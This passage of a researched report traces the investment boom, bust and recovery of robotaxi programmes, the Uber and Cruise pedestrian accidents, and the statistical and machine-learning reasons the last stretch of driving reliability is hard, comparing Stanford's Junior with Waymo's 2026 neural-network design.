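Several companies then entered the field in quick succession. Uber began its programme in 2015 and hired engineers from Carnegie Mellon, GM bought Cruise in 2016, and Ford committed $1 billion to a start-up called Argo AI in 2017. Argo's chief executive, Bryan Salesky, had worked on Boss, the car that won DARPA's 2007 race.

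McFarland writes that Uber feared being left out would destroy its business. The fear was reasonable. A McKinsey partner told the trade site All About Industries that the driver accounts for around 60% of a taxi's costs, so a rival that no longer paid drivers could charge less than Uber on every trip if its cars didn't cost too much to run. Carmakers had a similar worry, and Brookings observed that each wanted to be early or at least not to fall behind. The investment firm Comet Labs counted 263 companies working on some part of the technology.

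Valuations rose well before companies had a service to sell. According to McKinsey, investors valued Cruise at $14.6 billion in 2018, about a third of GM's stock market value. At the time, the public could not yet take driverless rides in Cruise's cars. Honda agreed to invest $750 million in Cruise and spend another $2 billion over 12 years on a vehicle the two companies would design together.

Brookings had expected growth to continue, with substantially more than $80 billion invested in 2018 alone. But McKinsey found that investment in autonomous driving peaked in 2017, dropped significantly and picked up again only from mid-2019. McKinsey's *Where does shared autonomous mobility go next?* dates the American peak to 2019, when shared self-driving services supposedly attracted $25 billion. That is about half of the $51 billion McKinsey had reported for all mobility technology worldwide that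 year, so the two analyses probably categorised investments differently. Both show investment surging in the second half of the 2010s.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving test car.

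The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

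The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its self-driving system was in use. The safety driver was the only remaining protection, and she was watching a television programme on her phone.

The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture". At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people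 to one.

The investigators did not trace the crash to a particular deadline, so the case is stronger evidence about management than about haste. The smaller crew comes closest to suggesting haste, because it let Uber run more test cars with the same staff, but it also removed the person most likely to notice that the driver was looking at her phone.

After the accident, Uber stopped testing on all public roads. It returned nine months later, in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and lower speeds. In April 2019 Toyota, SoftBank and the parts maker Denso agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's programme at a valuation of $7.25 billion. The journalist Christian Wolmar, quoted at length in Naked Capitalism's *Self Driving Cars Hit the Wall* (2023), lists Uber as the first company to leave the field, after the accident. The order is right, but given the 2019 investment, it suggests too direct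 a link between the accident and Uber's exit.

In December 2020, after the pandemic had cut its ride-hailing business, Uber sold its self-driving programme to Aurora, a company Chris Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal, so in effect it paid Aurora to take over the work.

### The money dries up

McKinsey estimates that investment in shared self-driving services in the United States fell to $3 billion in 2022, 88% below its 2019 peak. In China it fell to $2 billion, from $10 billion in 2017. Some of the decline came from inflation, the war in Ukraine and high energy prices, which made investors cautious about risky technology in general. McKinsey also mentions growing doubt about when the services would become commercial.

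Industry leaders surveyed for McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* raised their estimates of the investment needed before a first commercial launch by 30% to 100% compared with 2021, depending on the type of vehicle. They expected trucks that drive themselves for a whole journey to need more than $4 billion. Estimates usually fall as a technology gets close to market, so the increase was a bad sign.

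Argo AI closed in October 2022. Ford and Volkswagen, its two main backers, withdrew after it failed to attract new investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "things have changed" since the company planned to deploy self-driving cars in 2021, and Ford shifted its focus to driver assistance. Argo was still making technical progress when it closed, having begun testing with nobody at the wheel only that spring.

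Others had already chosen easier problems. Aurora had shifted towards trucks, which spend most of their time on motorways. Dave Ferguson, another veteran of Boss, had started a company whose vehicles carry only goods. Share prices of laser-sensor makers collapsed in 2022, and Velodyne, in which Ford had invested when announcing its 2021 target, agreed to merge with a competitor, Ouster.

Apple held out longer. It began work on a car in 2014, later dropped the idea of building the whole vehicle and then apparently returned to it. The Information estimated that Apple had cut its original team of 1,400 engineers to about 600 by 2020. Apple never announced a product, and in February 2024 its managers told the staff that the project was over. Press reports put the cost at more than $10 billion, but Apple has not published a figure. Apple could have afforded to continue, and in 2020 The Information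 had named it, Alphabet and Toyota as the only companies rich enough to do so.

### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

After Argo closed, Cruise was the last American carmaker's subsidiary working only on fully self-driving cars. In the summer of 2022 it ran a small night-time service in San Francisco, with 724 trips from June to August, by McFarland's figures. It lost $1.4 billion in the first nine months of that year. At that rate, it lost over $600,000 per trip that summer, but most of the money went into development, so this figure is a poor measure of what a ride cost. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, promised that 2023 would begin a "rapid scaling phase", and the service grew quickly.

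On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody aboard. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to examine the accident, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a side impact, but the woman was under the car, and the software no longer recognised that she was there. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised something was wrong and stayed put.

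Cruise's behaviour afterwards did at least as much damage as the accident. When its staff met regulators the next day, they already knew about the dragging but did not mention it. They tried to show it by playing the full video, but a poor internet connection apparently interrupted playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

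Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with the authorities. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had intended to deceive anyone at the meetings. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

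These investigators criticised Cruise's honesty more than the pace of its expansion. None was asked whether it had expanded too fast, so their findings cannot settle that question. But Cruise needed regulators' permission for each new city it planned to open in, which gave its staff a reason to play down bad news.

The accident affected Cruise's schedule far more than the Tempe crash had affected Uber's. Vogt resigned in November 2023. Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with safety drivers, but it never reopened its driverless service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi work and moved the engineers to driver assistance. It cited the growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the robotaxi business. Brooks had considered Cruise the early leader because it was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city.

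### The money comes back

Investment in self-driving cars recovered after Wolmar concluded in late 2023 that they were AI's greatest test and that AI had "failed miserably". Waymo closed its $5.6 billion round in October 2024, less than two months before GM gave up on Cruise. Two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, listed their shares in New York that autumn.

The largest round came in February 2026, when Waymo announced $16 billion in new capital at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money (*Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). Outside firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia led the round, but most of the money may have come from Waymo's parent, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Alphabet would contribute $13 billion. Waymo did not disclose how much each investor contributed.

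If that report is right, outside investors put in about $3 billion for roughly 2.4% of the company, and Waymo still depended mainly on Alphabet 17 years after the project began. The investors had good reason to study the price carefully, but the sale of such a small stake is weak evidence of what the rest of the company is worth.

Waymo's next financing was a $5 billion loan, its first debt, announced on 8 October 2026, according to *Alphabet's Waymo secures $5 billion term loan to accelerate expansion* (Jayaprakash). The lenders included the investment firms PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. A shareholder can accept a high chance of failure in return for a small chance of an enormous gain, but a lender gets only interest and has to expect repayment. The loan therefore suggests that careful investors now expect Waymo to survive, or at least expect Alphabet not to let it fail. Waymo will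 use some of the money to enlarge its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

Including the loan, Waymo has raised $32.3 billion since 2020. More than four fifths of that, $26.6 billion, came in October 2024 or later, when its cars were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. This later money pays for vehicles and expansion, and came too late to fund the first driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020.

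### Ten programmes compared

The table compares the main programmes. Companies report their finances differently, so the money column mixes losses, research budgets, purchase prices and money raised. These figures are not directly comparable, and money raised may not have been spent yet. The dates for first service use the strict meaning of driverless, so they exclude rides with an employee in either front seat.

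| Programme | Start | Money | First driverless public service | Fate | Source for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, then Waymo | 2009 | $3.5 billion spent by early 2020; $27.3 billion in equity and $5 billion in debt raised since | Phoenix, 2020 | Operating, US leader | The Information; NBC Los Angeles; Waymo; Jayaprakash |
| Cruise | 2013, GM from 2016 | About $8.4 billion in losses, 2018 to 2023 | San Francisco, 2022 | GM ended funding in December 2024 | GM's annual reports |
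| Baidu | 2013 | No separate figure | Wuhan and Chongqing, 2022 | Operating | None |
| Apple | 2014 | Over $10 billion | None | Cancelled in February 2024 | Press reports |
| Zoox | 2014 | About $1.2 billion purchase price in 2020; later spending undisclosed | Las Vegas, 2025 | Operating, owned by Amazon | Press reports |
| Tesla | 2014, with driver assistance | No separate figure | None by the end of 2025 | Continuing | None |
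| Uber | 2015 | $457 million in 2018, including some related research | None | Passed to Aurora in 2020 | Uber's share prospectus |
| Argo AI | 2016 | $2.7 billion written off by Ford; $2.6 billion committed by Volkswagen | None | Closed in October 2022 | Company statements |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | About $275 million on research, 2022 and 2023 | Beijing, 2023 | Operating, listed in 2024 | Share prospectus |
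| WeRide | 2017 | About $250 million on research, 2022 and 2023 | 2025 | Operating, listed in 2024 | Share prospectus |

Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. Apple reportedly spent more than $10 billion without ever offering a ride, while Pony.ai opened a driverless service on a research budget of well under $200 million a year. Cruise lost about $4.6 billion in 2022 and 2023, about 17 times what Pony.ai spent on research in the same period. The comparison is unfair to Cruise because its losses include the cost of running its service and because engineers are paid less in China. Pony.ai also started later and could learn from others' attempts. But these differences would have to be very large to account for a factor of 17.

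The time from start to first service varied much less between programmes than spending did. The six programmes that opened a driverless service took between 7 and 11 years, with Waymo and Zoox the slowest at 11. Uber gave up after 5 years and Argo after 6, both sooner than any of the six had opened a service, so their closures are little evidence of whether their technology would have worked. The closures do show that the owners, who had planned for a launch around 2021, were not prepared to pay for several more years of development. Apple paid for ten years of development and still had no service, so long funding did not guarantee a launch.

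## Why is the last part of driving so hard?

All six programmes that opened a driverless service took at least seven years to do it, although Boss had driven through light traffic with nobody aboard in 2007. A test fleet practises staying in lane, stopping at junctions and following the car ahead all day. A car that does these things perfectly can still kill someone in a situation that comes up once in ten million miles. Its engineers have to discover that situation, train the car to handle it and show that the training worked, and each step gets harder as failures get rarer.

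### Showing that a car is safe enough

Fatal crashes are rare per mile driven. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no worse than human drivers, in a report for the research organisation RAND called *Driving to Safety*.

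Their simplest calculation assumes that the cars have no fatal crashes at all. Suppose a car has a probability r of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record would be surprising luck for a car with rate r, so a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. The distance needed is therefore:

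e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

By the same method, a single death along the way raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are slightly better takes far more driving, according to Kalra and Paddock's main results, which are all at 95% confidence.

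| What the cars must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A lower rate than humans, if they are 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

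The 11-billion-mile figure depends heavily on the assumption that the cars are only 20% better than human drivers. Under an exact version of the same calculation, a car with a death rate 80% below the human one would have an 87% chance of proving itself safer than people after about 580 million miles. The human rate also changes, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.20 in 2024. The distance a car would need to drive without a death ranges from 173 million to 275 million miles, depending on the year chosen.

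By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly RAND's minimum. But that minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and RAND's death rate covers all American roads, while Waymo's safety comparison covers city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. RAND had called it impossible to drive such distances before putting the cars into service, and so far it has been right, since Waymo drove most of its miles while running a taxi service.

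Counting less severe crashes makes the proof much quicker because there are more of them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study by the American insurers' research institute of about 50 million driverless miles. Average human drivers would have had about half a death over that distance. The driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, which is enough to fix the rate to within about 25% by RAND's formula for precision. But minor crashes can have different causes from fatal ones. A car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in traffic and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

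Simulation also lets a company replay one dangerous moment thousands of times, with the pedestrian a little faster or the road a little wetter, without hurting anyone. Kalra and Paddock recommended it alongside scenario tests and pilot studies, though they expected some uncertainty to remain with any method. A company can't simply add simulated miles to n in the formula, because the formula works only if the miles are a fair sample of real driving. A simulator contains only situations that somebody recorded or imagined, and if its pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, the car will look safer than it is.

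### The long tail

Engineers use "long tail" for the many road situations that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a car is safe. In 2023, people found that they could disable a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The same year, a Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. The accident that ended Cruise's driverless service began when another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. Boss's team had prepared a playbook of over 250 situations in 2007, but a much longer one could easily have missed all three.

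A simple model gives a feel for how much driving it takes to find such cases. It is only an illustration. Suppose the number of different kinds of situation that a fleet has met after n miles grows as n^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The rate at which it meets new kinds then falls as n^(α−1). Suppose also that engineers fix every kind permanently after the fleet has met it once, so that only new kinds cause failures. To cut the failure rate tenfold, the fleet must multiply its total miles by a factor k:

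k^(α−1) = 1/10

k = 10^(1/(1−α))

As α rises from near 0 to 0.5, k rises from about 10 to 100. A high α means a heavy tail, in which rare situations are so numerous that the fleet keeps finding new ones. The table below applies the model to a fleet that has driven a million miles and now meets a new kind of situation every 1,000 miles.

| | α near 0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total miles until a new kind appears only every 10,000 miles | 10 million | 100 million |
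| Total miles until a new kind appears only every 100,000 miles | 100 million | 10 billion |
| New kinds to fix for the first tenfold improvement | About 2,300 | 18,000 |
| New kinds to fix for the next tenfold improvement | About 2,300 | 180,000 |

The two columns start from the same record, so a company could not tell from its failure rate at that point which column applied to it. It could tell after another 9 million miles, when the rate would have fallen to about a tenth of its earlier value if α were near 0, but only to about a third if α were 0.5.

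Public data barely test the model, because companies report crashes, not new kinds of situation. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% at 271 million. If all these crashes came from new situations and α were 0.5, the reduction should have grown to about 86%. But the mix of cities and streets changed in between, and nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Even a better robot driver might be unable to prevent many of these, since another car may have run into it. Over the same period, the rate of serious crashes fell from 92% to 95% below the human rate, but the later figure rests on only about three crashes.

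### The curse of rarity

The model optimistically assumes that one encounter with a situation is enough to learn how to handle it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that a neural network can keep failing in a rare situation even when its training data contain examples. They consider the shape of the tail, which α describes, less important than the rarity of dangerous moments and the many variables each one combines, such as the weather, the road and the behaviour of everyone nearby.

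Their argument is mathematical. A neural network learns by small corrections. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's parameters, and applies the average. Suppose one example in a million shows a dangerous moment, and the others teach the network nothing about danger on average but still add random noise to the correction. A batch of 1,000 examples will contain no dangerous moment 99.9% of the time, so nearly every correction will be noise as far as danger is concerned.

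Liu and Feng compare this ordinary average with one in which every harmless example counts as zero. Both give the right correction in the long run. But Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the ordinary average, a measure of its noise, is at least 1/p times that of the other average, where p is the share of dangerous examples. In their 2022 preprint's example, p is one in a million, so the variance is at least a million times as large. Averaging over more examples reduces variance in proportion, so the ordinary method would need about a million times as many examples for an equally reliable correction.

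They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which they measure on a logarithmic scale where one in a thousand is 3 and one in a million is 6. In terms of plain probability, the variance grows only in proportion to rarity, so an event that is ten times as rare makes the variance ten times as large.

The proof also assumes that dangerous and harmless examples produce corrections of about the same size. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Later, a network probably needs only tiny corrections for familiar scenes and larger ones for surprising ones, which would reduce the noise. The factor of a million therefore probably describes untrained networks better than it describes Waymo's or Tesla's software.

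Their survey of other research suggests that the problem is still large in practice. In safety-critical perception tasks, ordinary examples often outnumber the critical ones by more than a million to one. The usual methods for unbalanced data cope with ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Sequences of errors are rarer than single errors but can be more dangerous. A car that misclassifies an object in one video frame usually recovers in the next, but a run of such errors came before the death in Tempe.

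Learning gets harder as a self-driving car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from. According to the preprint, test cars in California in 2021 had about one disengagement every 50,000 miles, counting each time the software handed over control or the safety driver took over. At that rate, a team gets about 20 cases to study from every million miles, and a tenfold improvement would reduce that to two.

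Training only on dangerous moments would avoid much of the noise, but someone has to identify them first. The network needs examples of near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Liu and Feng suggest better use of rare data, networks that generalise better, and ways to make dangerous moments less frequent. They point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, so learning to handle a long tail of rare situations need not require endless practice.

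### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and remembers the ride as perfect. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time".

A flawless ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe, because an unsafe car can also complete one. A car that makes a serious mistake every 100 miles will complete a 10-mile ride without one about 90% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is better than that would take about 30 flawless rides in a row. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that self-driving test cars had one accident per 42,017 miles between 2014 and 2017, compared with one per 500,000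 miles or so for ordinary cars. On a 10-mile trip, the test car would avoid an accident 99.98% of the time and the ordinary car 99.998% of the time. No passenger could notice the difference. A company demonstrating its car can also choose the route and the weather.

Karpathy calls the long stretch between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. The product may have to reach 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, and he says each extra nine takes the same amount of work. He thinks the gap is widest where mistakes have very serious consequences, as they do in driving.

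He did not say what the percentages are percentages of. If they refer to 10-mile trips, they can be compared with human driving.

| Trips without a failure | Miles between failures | A comparable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 100 | A good demonstration |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | California test cars had accidents somewhat more often, every 42,017 miles |
| 99.999% | 1 million | Reported injuries on American roads, every 1.3 million miles |
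| 99.99999% | 100 million | Deaths on American roads, every 92 million miles |

On this reading, a car that gives a good demonstration needs about six more nines to match the human death rate. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, six more would take 10 to 15 years. That is plausible, since people could ride across San Francisco with nobody at the wheel ten years after Karpathy's perfect trip. But he was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained. A service could also open with fewer than seven nines, because not every software failure causes a death.

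Karpathy's claim that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work comes from experience, and he offered no measurements. In the long-tail model, the claim holds if α is near 0, because each tenfold improvement then requires about the same number of fixes. With α = 0.5, each tenfold improvement requires ten times as many fixes as the one before. Karpathy could still be right in that case if fixes became more productive, for example if one improvement to a network dealt with hundreds of rare situations at once.

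Equal work also doesn't guarantee equal time. If a fleet drives the same distance every year, each nine takes at least ten times as long as the one before, because the fleet has to multiply its total miles by the same factor again. Equal calendar time per nine requires total miles to grow exponentially. If they grow by a factor G each year, then:

years per nine = 1 ÷ ((1 − α) × log10 G)

If a fleet's total miles grew tenfold every year, its failure rate would fall tenfold (one more "nine" of reliability) every year with α near 0, and every two years with α = 0.5.

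Waymo announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271 million, so its total grew tenfold about every 17 months. In the model, that pace adds another nine every 17 months if α is near 0 and every 34 months if α = 0.5. These figures exclude Waymo's earlier miles with safety drivers, so its total experience grew more slowly.

Growth has also slowed. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to its previous total of 221 million. If the total kept growing by the same percentage each quarter, it would take about 34 months to rise tenfold. If Waymo instead kept driving 50 million miles a quarter, a tenfold increase would take 12 years and a hundredfold increase 134 years. With five times as many cars, as Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, those times would fall to roughly 2.4 and 27 years. A bigger fleet therefore helps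 a company find rare situations as well as sell more rides, although its cars also encounter more of those situations each day.

### Is the tail finite in a mapped city?

A robotaxi serves a mapped area with a limited number of streets, so perhaps its engineers can finish working through everything that happens there. If they could, the last nines of reliability would be easy. In a city with 10,000 kinds of difficult situation, each occurring once per million miles, a new fleet would meet a new kind every 100 miles. After 10 million miles, it would have seen nearly all of them and would meet a new kind only every 2.2 million miles. Every further 2.3 million miles would cut the rate of new kinds tenfold.

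Real situations are not equally common, which weakens the argument considerably. A finite list of situations that includes some extremely rare ones looks endless until the fleet has driven far enough to encounter them. Waymo's longest record in one metropolitan area is 92 million miles, in Phoenix, which is also the distance Americans drive per traffic death. If a deadly kind of situation arises there once in 100 million miles, Waymo's cars have had only about a 60% chance of encountering it.

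People also create new problems for self-driving cars. Once robotaxis were operating in San Francisco, for example, people began disabling them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Developers could not have predicted this from a map of the city, even one that included every street.

Waymo's results in Atlanta suggest that much of what its software learns in one city carries over to others. Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over roughly its first 5.4 million miles there. If the software had mainly memorised the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco, it would probably have done much worse. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in that many miles, so the distance is still too short to show much about how the software handles the rarest and worst situations.

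### Is it enough to stop?

A better way to deal with the long tail is for the car to detect that a situation is strange, stop safely and ask for help, even if it doesn't understand the situation. Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle every 10,000 miles and recognises 99% of such situations in time to stop. It will then make an uncontrolled mistake only once every million miles, a hundredfold improvement without solving any of the situations. Level 4 systems depend on this fallback, and it is probably an important reason why robotaxi services could open before anyone had solved all the rare situations.

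The car still has to recognise the danger, and a cautious setting produces false alarms, which were Uber's reason for delaying braking in its Tempe car. Even one stop every 10,000 miles would mean about 55 a day across Waymo's fleet at its mileage in the second quarter of 2026, some of them in front of a bus or a fire engine. These stops may never appear in injury statistics. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), argues that companies' safety dashboards can understate odd cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

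Stopping can be the wrong choice, such as on a railway crossing or in wet concrete. People also used traffic cones to exploit the cars' tendency to stop. In the Cruise accident in San Francisco, however, the car should have stayed where it had stopped.

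## Which technical advances narrowed the gap, and who paid for them?

A car can stop for a strange situation only if its software notices it in time, and software has become much better at this since 2010. On paper, the best prototypes of that time could already do most of a robotaxi's job. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) described Stanford's Junior three years after it came second in DARPA's last race. Junior could determine its side-to-side position in the lane to within 10 cm, read traffic lights, and tell cyclists from pedestrians and cars.

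But Junior had driven only hundreds of miles in real conditions, always with a safety driver. A 2026 robotaxi drives without one. It can also predict how several road users will react to one another and partly interpret scenes its engineers never described, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

### A cyclist and a parked van in 2010

DARPA's races never tested how a car responds to a cyclist swerving into its lane. Even the 2007 race excluded cyclists, as *Autonomous Driving* (Berger and Rumpe, 2014) notes. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour and a cyclist 40 metres ahead, riding at 11 miles an hour, swerves into its lane to get around a parked van. Unless the car brakes, it will reach her in a little under five seconds.

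Junior's main sensor was a spinning lidar, which fired 64 laser beams and measured the distance to whatever they hit. The software removed the ground points and grouped the rest into clusters. A cyclist, for example, should have formed one cluster. The software then estimated each cluster's position and speed with a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine a predicted position with a noisy new measurement. One classifier used the cluster's shape in each scan, another used its motion over time, and together they labeled the cluster. The label was correct about 98% of the time if the grouping and tracking had worked.

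Those earlier steps were the main weakness. When a pedestrian pressed the button at a crossing, the software merged him with the pole and failed to recognise him. It could also miss a cyclist passing close to a van by including the cyclist in the van's cluster.

Prediction was basic because the tracker stored only position and speed. It had nothing to indicate that cyclists go around parked vehicles, so the natural forecast was that the cyclist would ride straight into the back of the van.

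To plan its own path, Junior generated thousands of candidates a second and calculated a cost for each. For sideways movement the formula was:

cost = k₁ × ∫ (jerk)² dt + k₂ × T + k₃ × d²

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, T is the duration of the manoeuvre, and d is the car's distance from the centre line at the end. The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the balance between comfort, speed and accuracy. A similar formula covered braking and the gap to the vehicle in front. The software discarded paths too sharp for the car and chose the remaining path with the lowest score. A controller then used a physical model of the car to turn that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

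Once the cyclist was in the lane, this system could treat her as the vehicle in front and slow down smoothly, but reacting before then was difficult. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) reports that new sensor data took about 300 milliseconds to affect the steering or brakes in the 2007 version of the car. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels four metres in that time.

### The same scene in 2026

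Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that uses neural networks for most of this work. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't inspect the software. Tsui presents the same basic design in *ML at Waymo* (2026).

A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines recent camera, lidar and radar data. It produces a list of objects, as Junior's software did, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can capture details engineers didn't define in advance, perhaps including a cyclist's glance over her shoulder. A second network, the world decoder, uses these outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

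The car can therefore start to slow before the cyclist moves. The networks have learned from many recorded examples that cyclists go round parked vans, so nobody has to write a rule for it. During training, an error in the final path can lead to corrections in every earlier stage, including perception. Separate software checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

Waymo uses a slower branch for stranger scenes, a vision-language model that it trained using Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning next to a clear lane. The lidar would show enough room to pass, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round. Control has probably changed least since 2010, because following a chosen path depends mostly on physics.

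### Learning to see and predict

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won a contest for software that labels photographs. Their deep neural network, trained on two graphics cards made for video games, had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Neither the method nor the hardware came from the car industry.

Before deep learning, engineers often had to design the features that software looked for. A 2011 system reviewed by Berger and Rumpe, for example, tracked cyclists by fitting a flexible template of their shape to camera images. A deep network learns such features from labelled examples. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) called the DARPA-era systems outdated and said newer ones used advances in parallel computing and computer vision.

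Prediction later improved with the help of the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Waymo's researchers adapted it to traffic in a model called MotionLM (2023), which predicts each road user's next small movement from the movements so far, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words so far. In a set of Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke describes MotionLM's architecture as similar to a large language model's.

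A later version of the model uses five seconds of history to jointly predict the movements of eight road users over the next eleven seconds, in half-second steps. At each step, every predicted movement depends on what all eight have done so far. If the cyclist swerves at one step, the car can brake at the next and the driver behind can react after that. Running the model many times gives many possible futures, including some in which the cyclist waits behind the van. The transformer came from general AI research, but Waymo had to supply the driving data and work out how to represent traffic as a sequence.

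### Practising in simulation

The driving programmes did most of the work on simulation themselves. The simplest method replays a recorded drive, but the recorded traffic can't react to the car. If the car brakes, a recorded lorry behind it may pass straight through it. In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the car, so engineers can see what its decisions lead to. Waymo also uses closed-loop simulation for reinforcement learning, in which the software improves by trial and error. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles.

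A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that traditional simulators depend heavily on the data that companies collect on the road. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that produces both camera and lidar images and is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating virtual worlds. Because Genie 3 was trained on an enormous and varied collection of videos, the simulator can create events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

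This is a clear case of a driving company benefiting from general AI research. Waymo probably got access more easily than its rivals because Alphabet owns both Waymo and DeepMind. Checking that the generated elephant moves like a real one is much harder than checking that it looks like one.

### Cheaper lidar and faster chips

David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, developed Junior's spinning lidar after entering DARPA's desert race. The thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) credits the device with making real-time, 360-degree lidar sensing possible for cars. Early units cost about $75,000, more than most cars. Waymo designed its own lidar and announced in 2017 that it had cut the cost by over 90%. Carmakers, especially in China, later ordered so many simpler lidars for driver assistance that the price of some models fell to a few hundred dollars.

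Levinson and colleagues wrote that Junior's two Intel computers, with 18 processor cores between them, had more than enough power. That was true for hand-written software, but deep networks need far more arithmetic. The chips that made deep networks practical descend from graphics processors. Video gamers and later data centres largely paid for the development of those processors, and self-driving companies were small customers by comparison.

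### How much of the driving should one network do?

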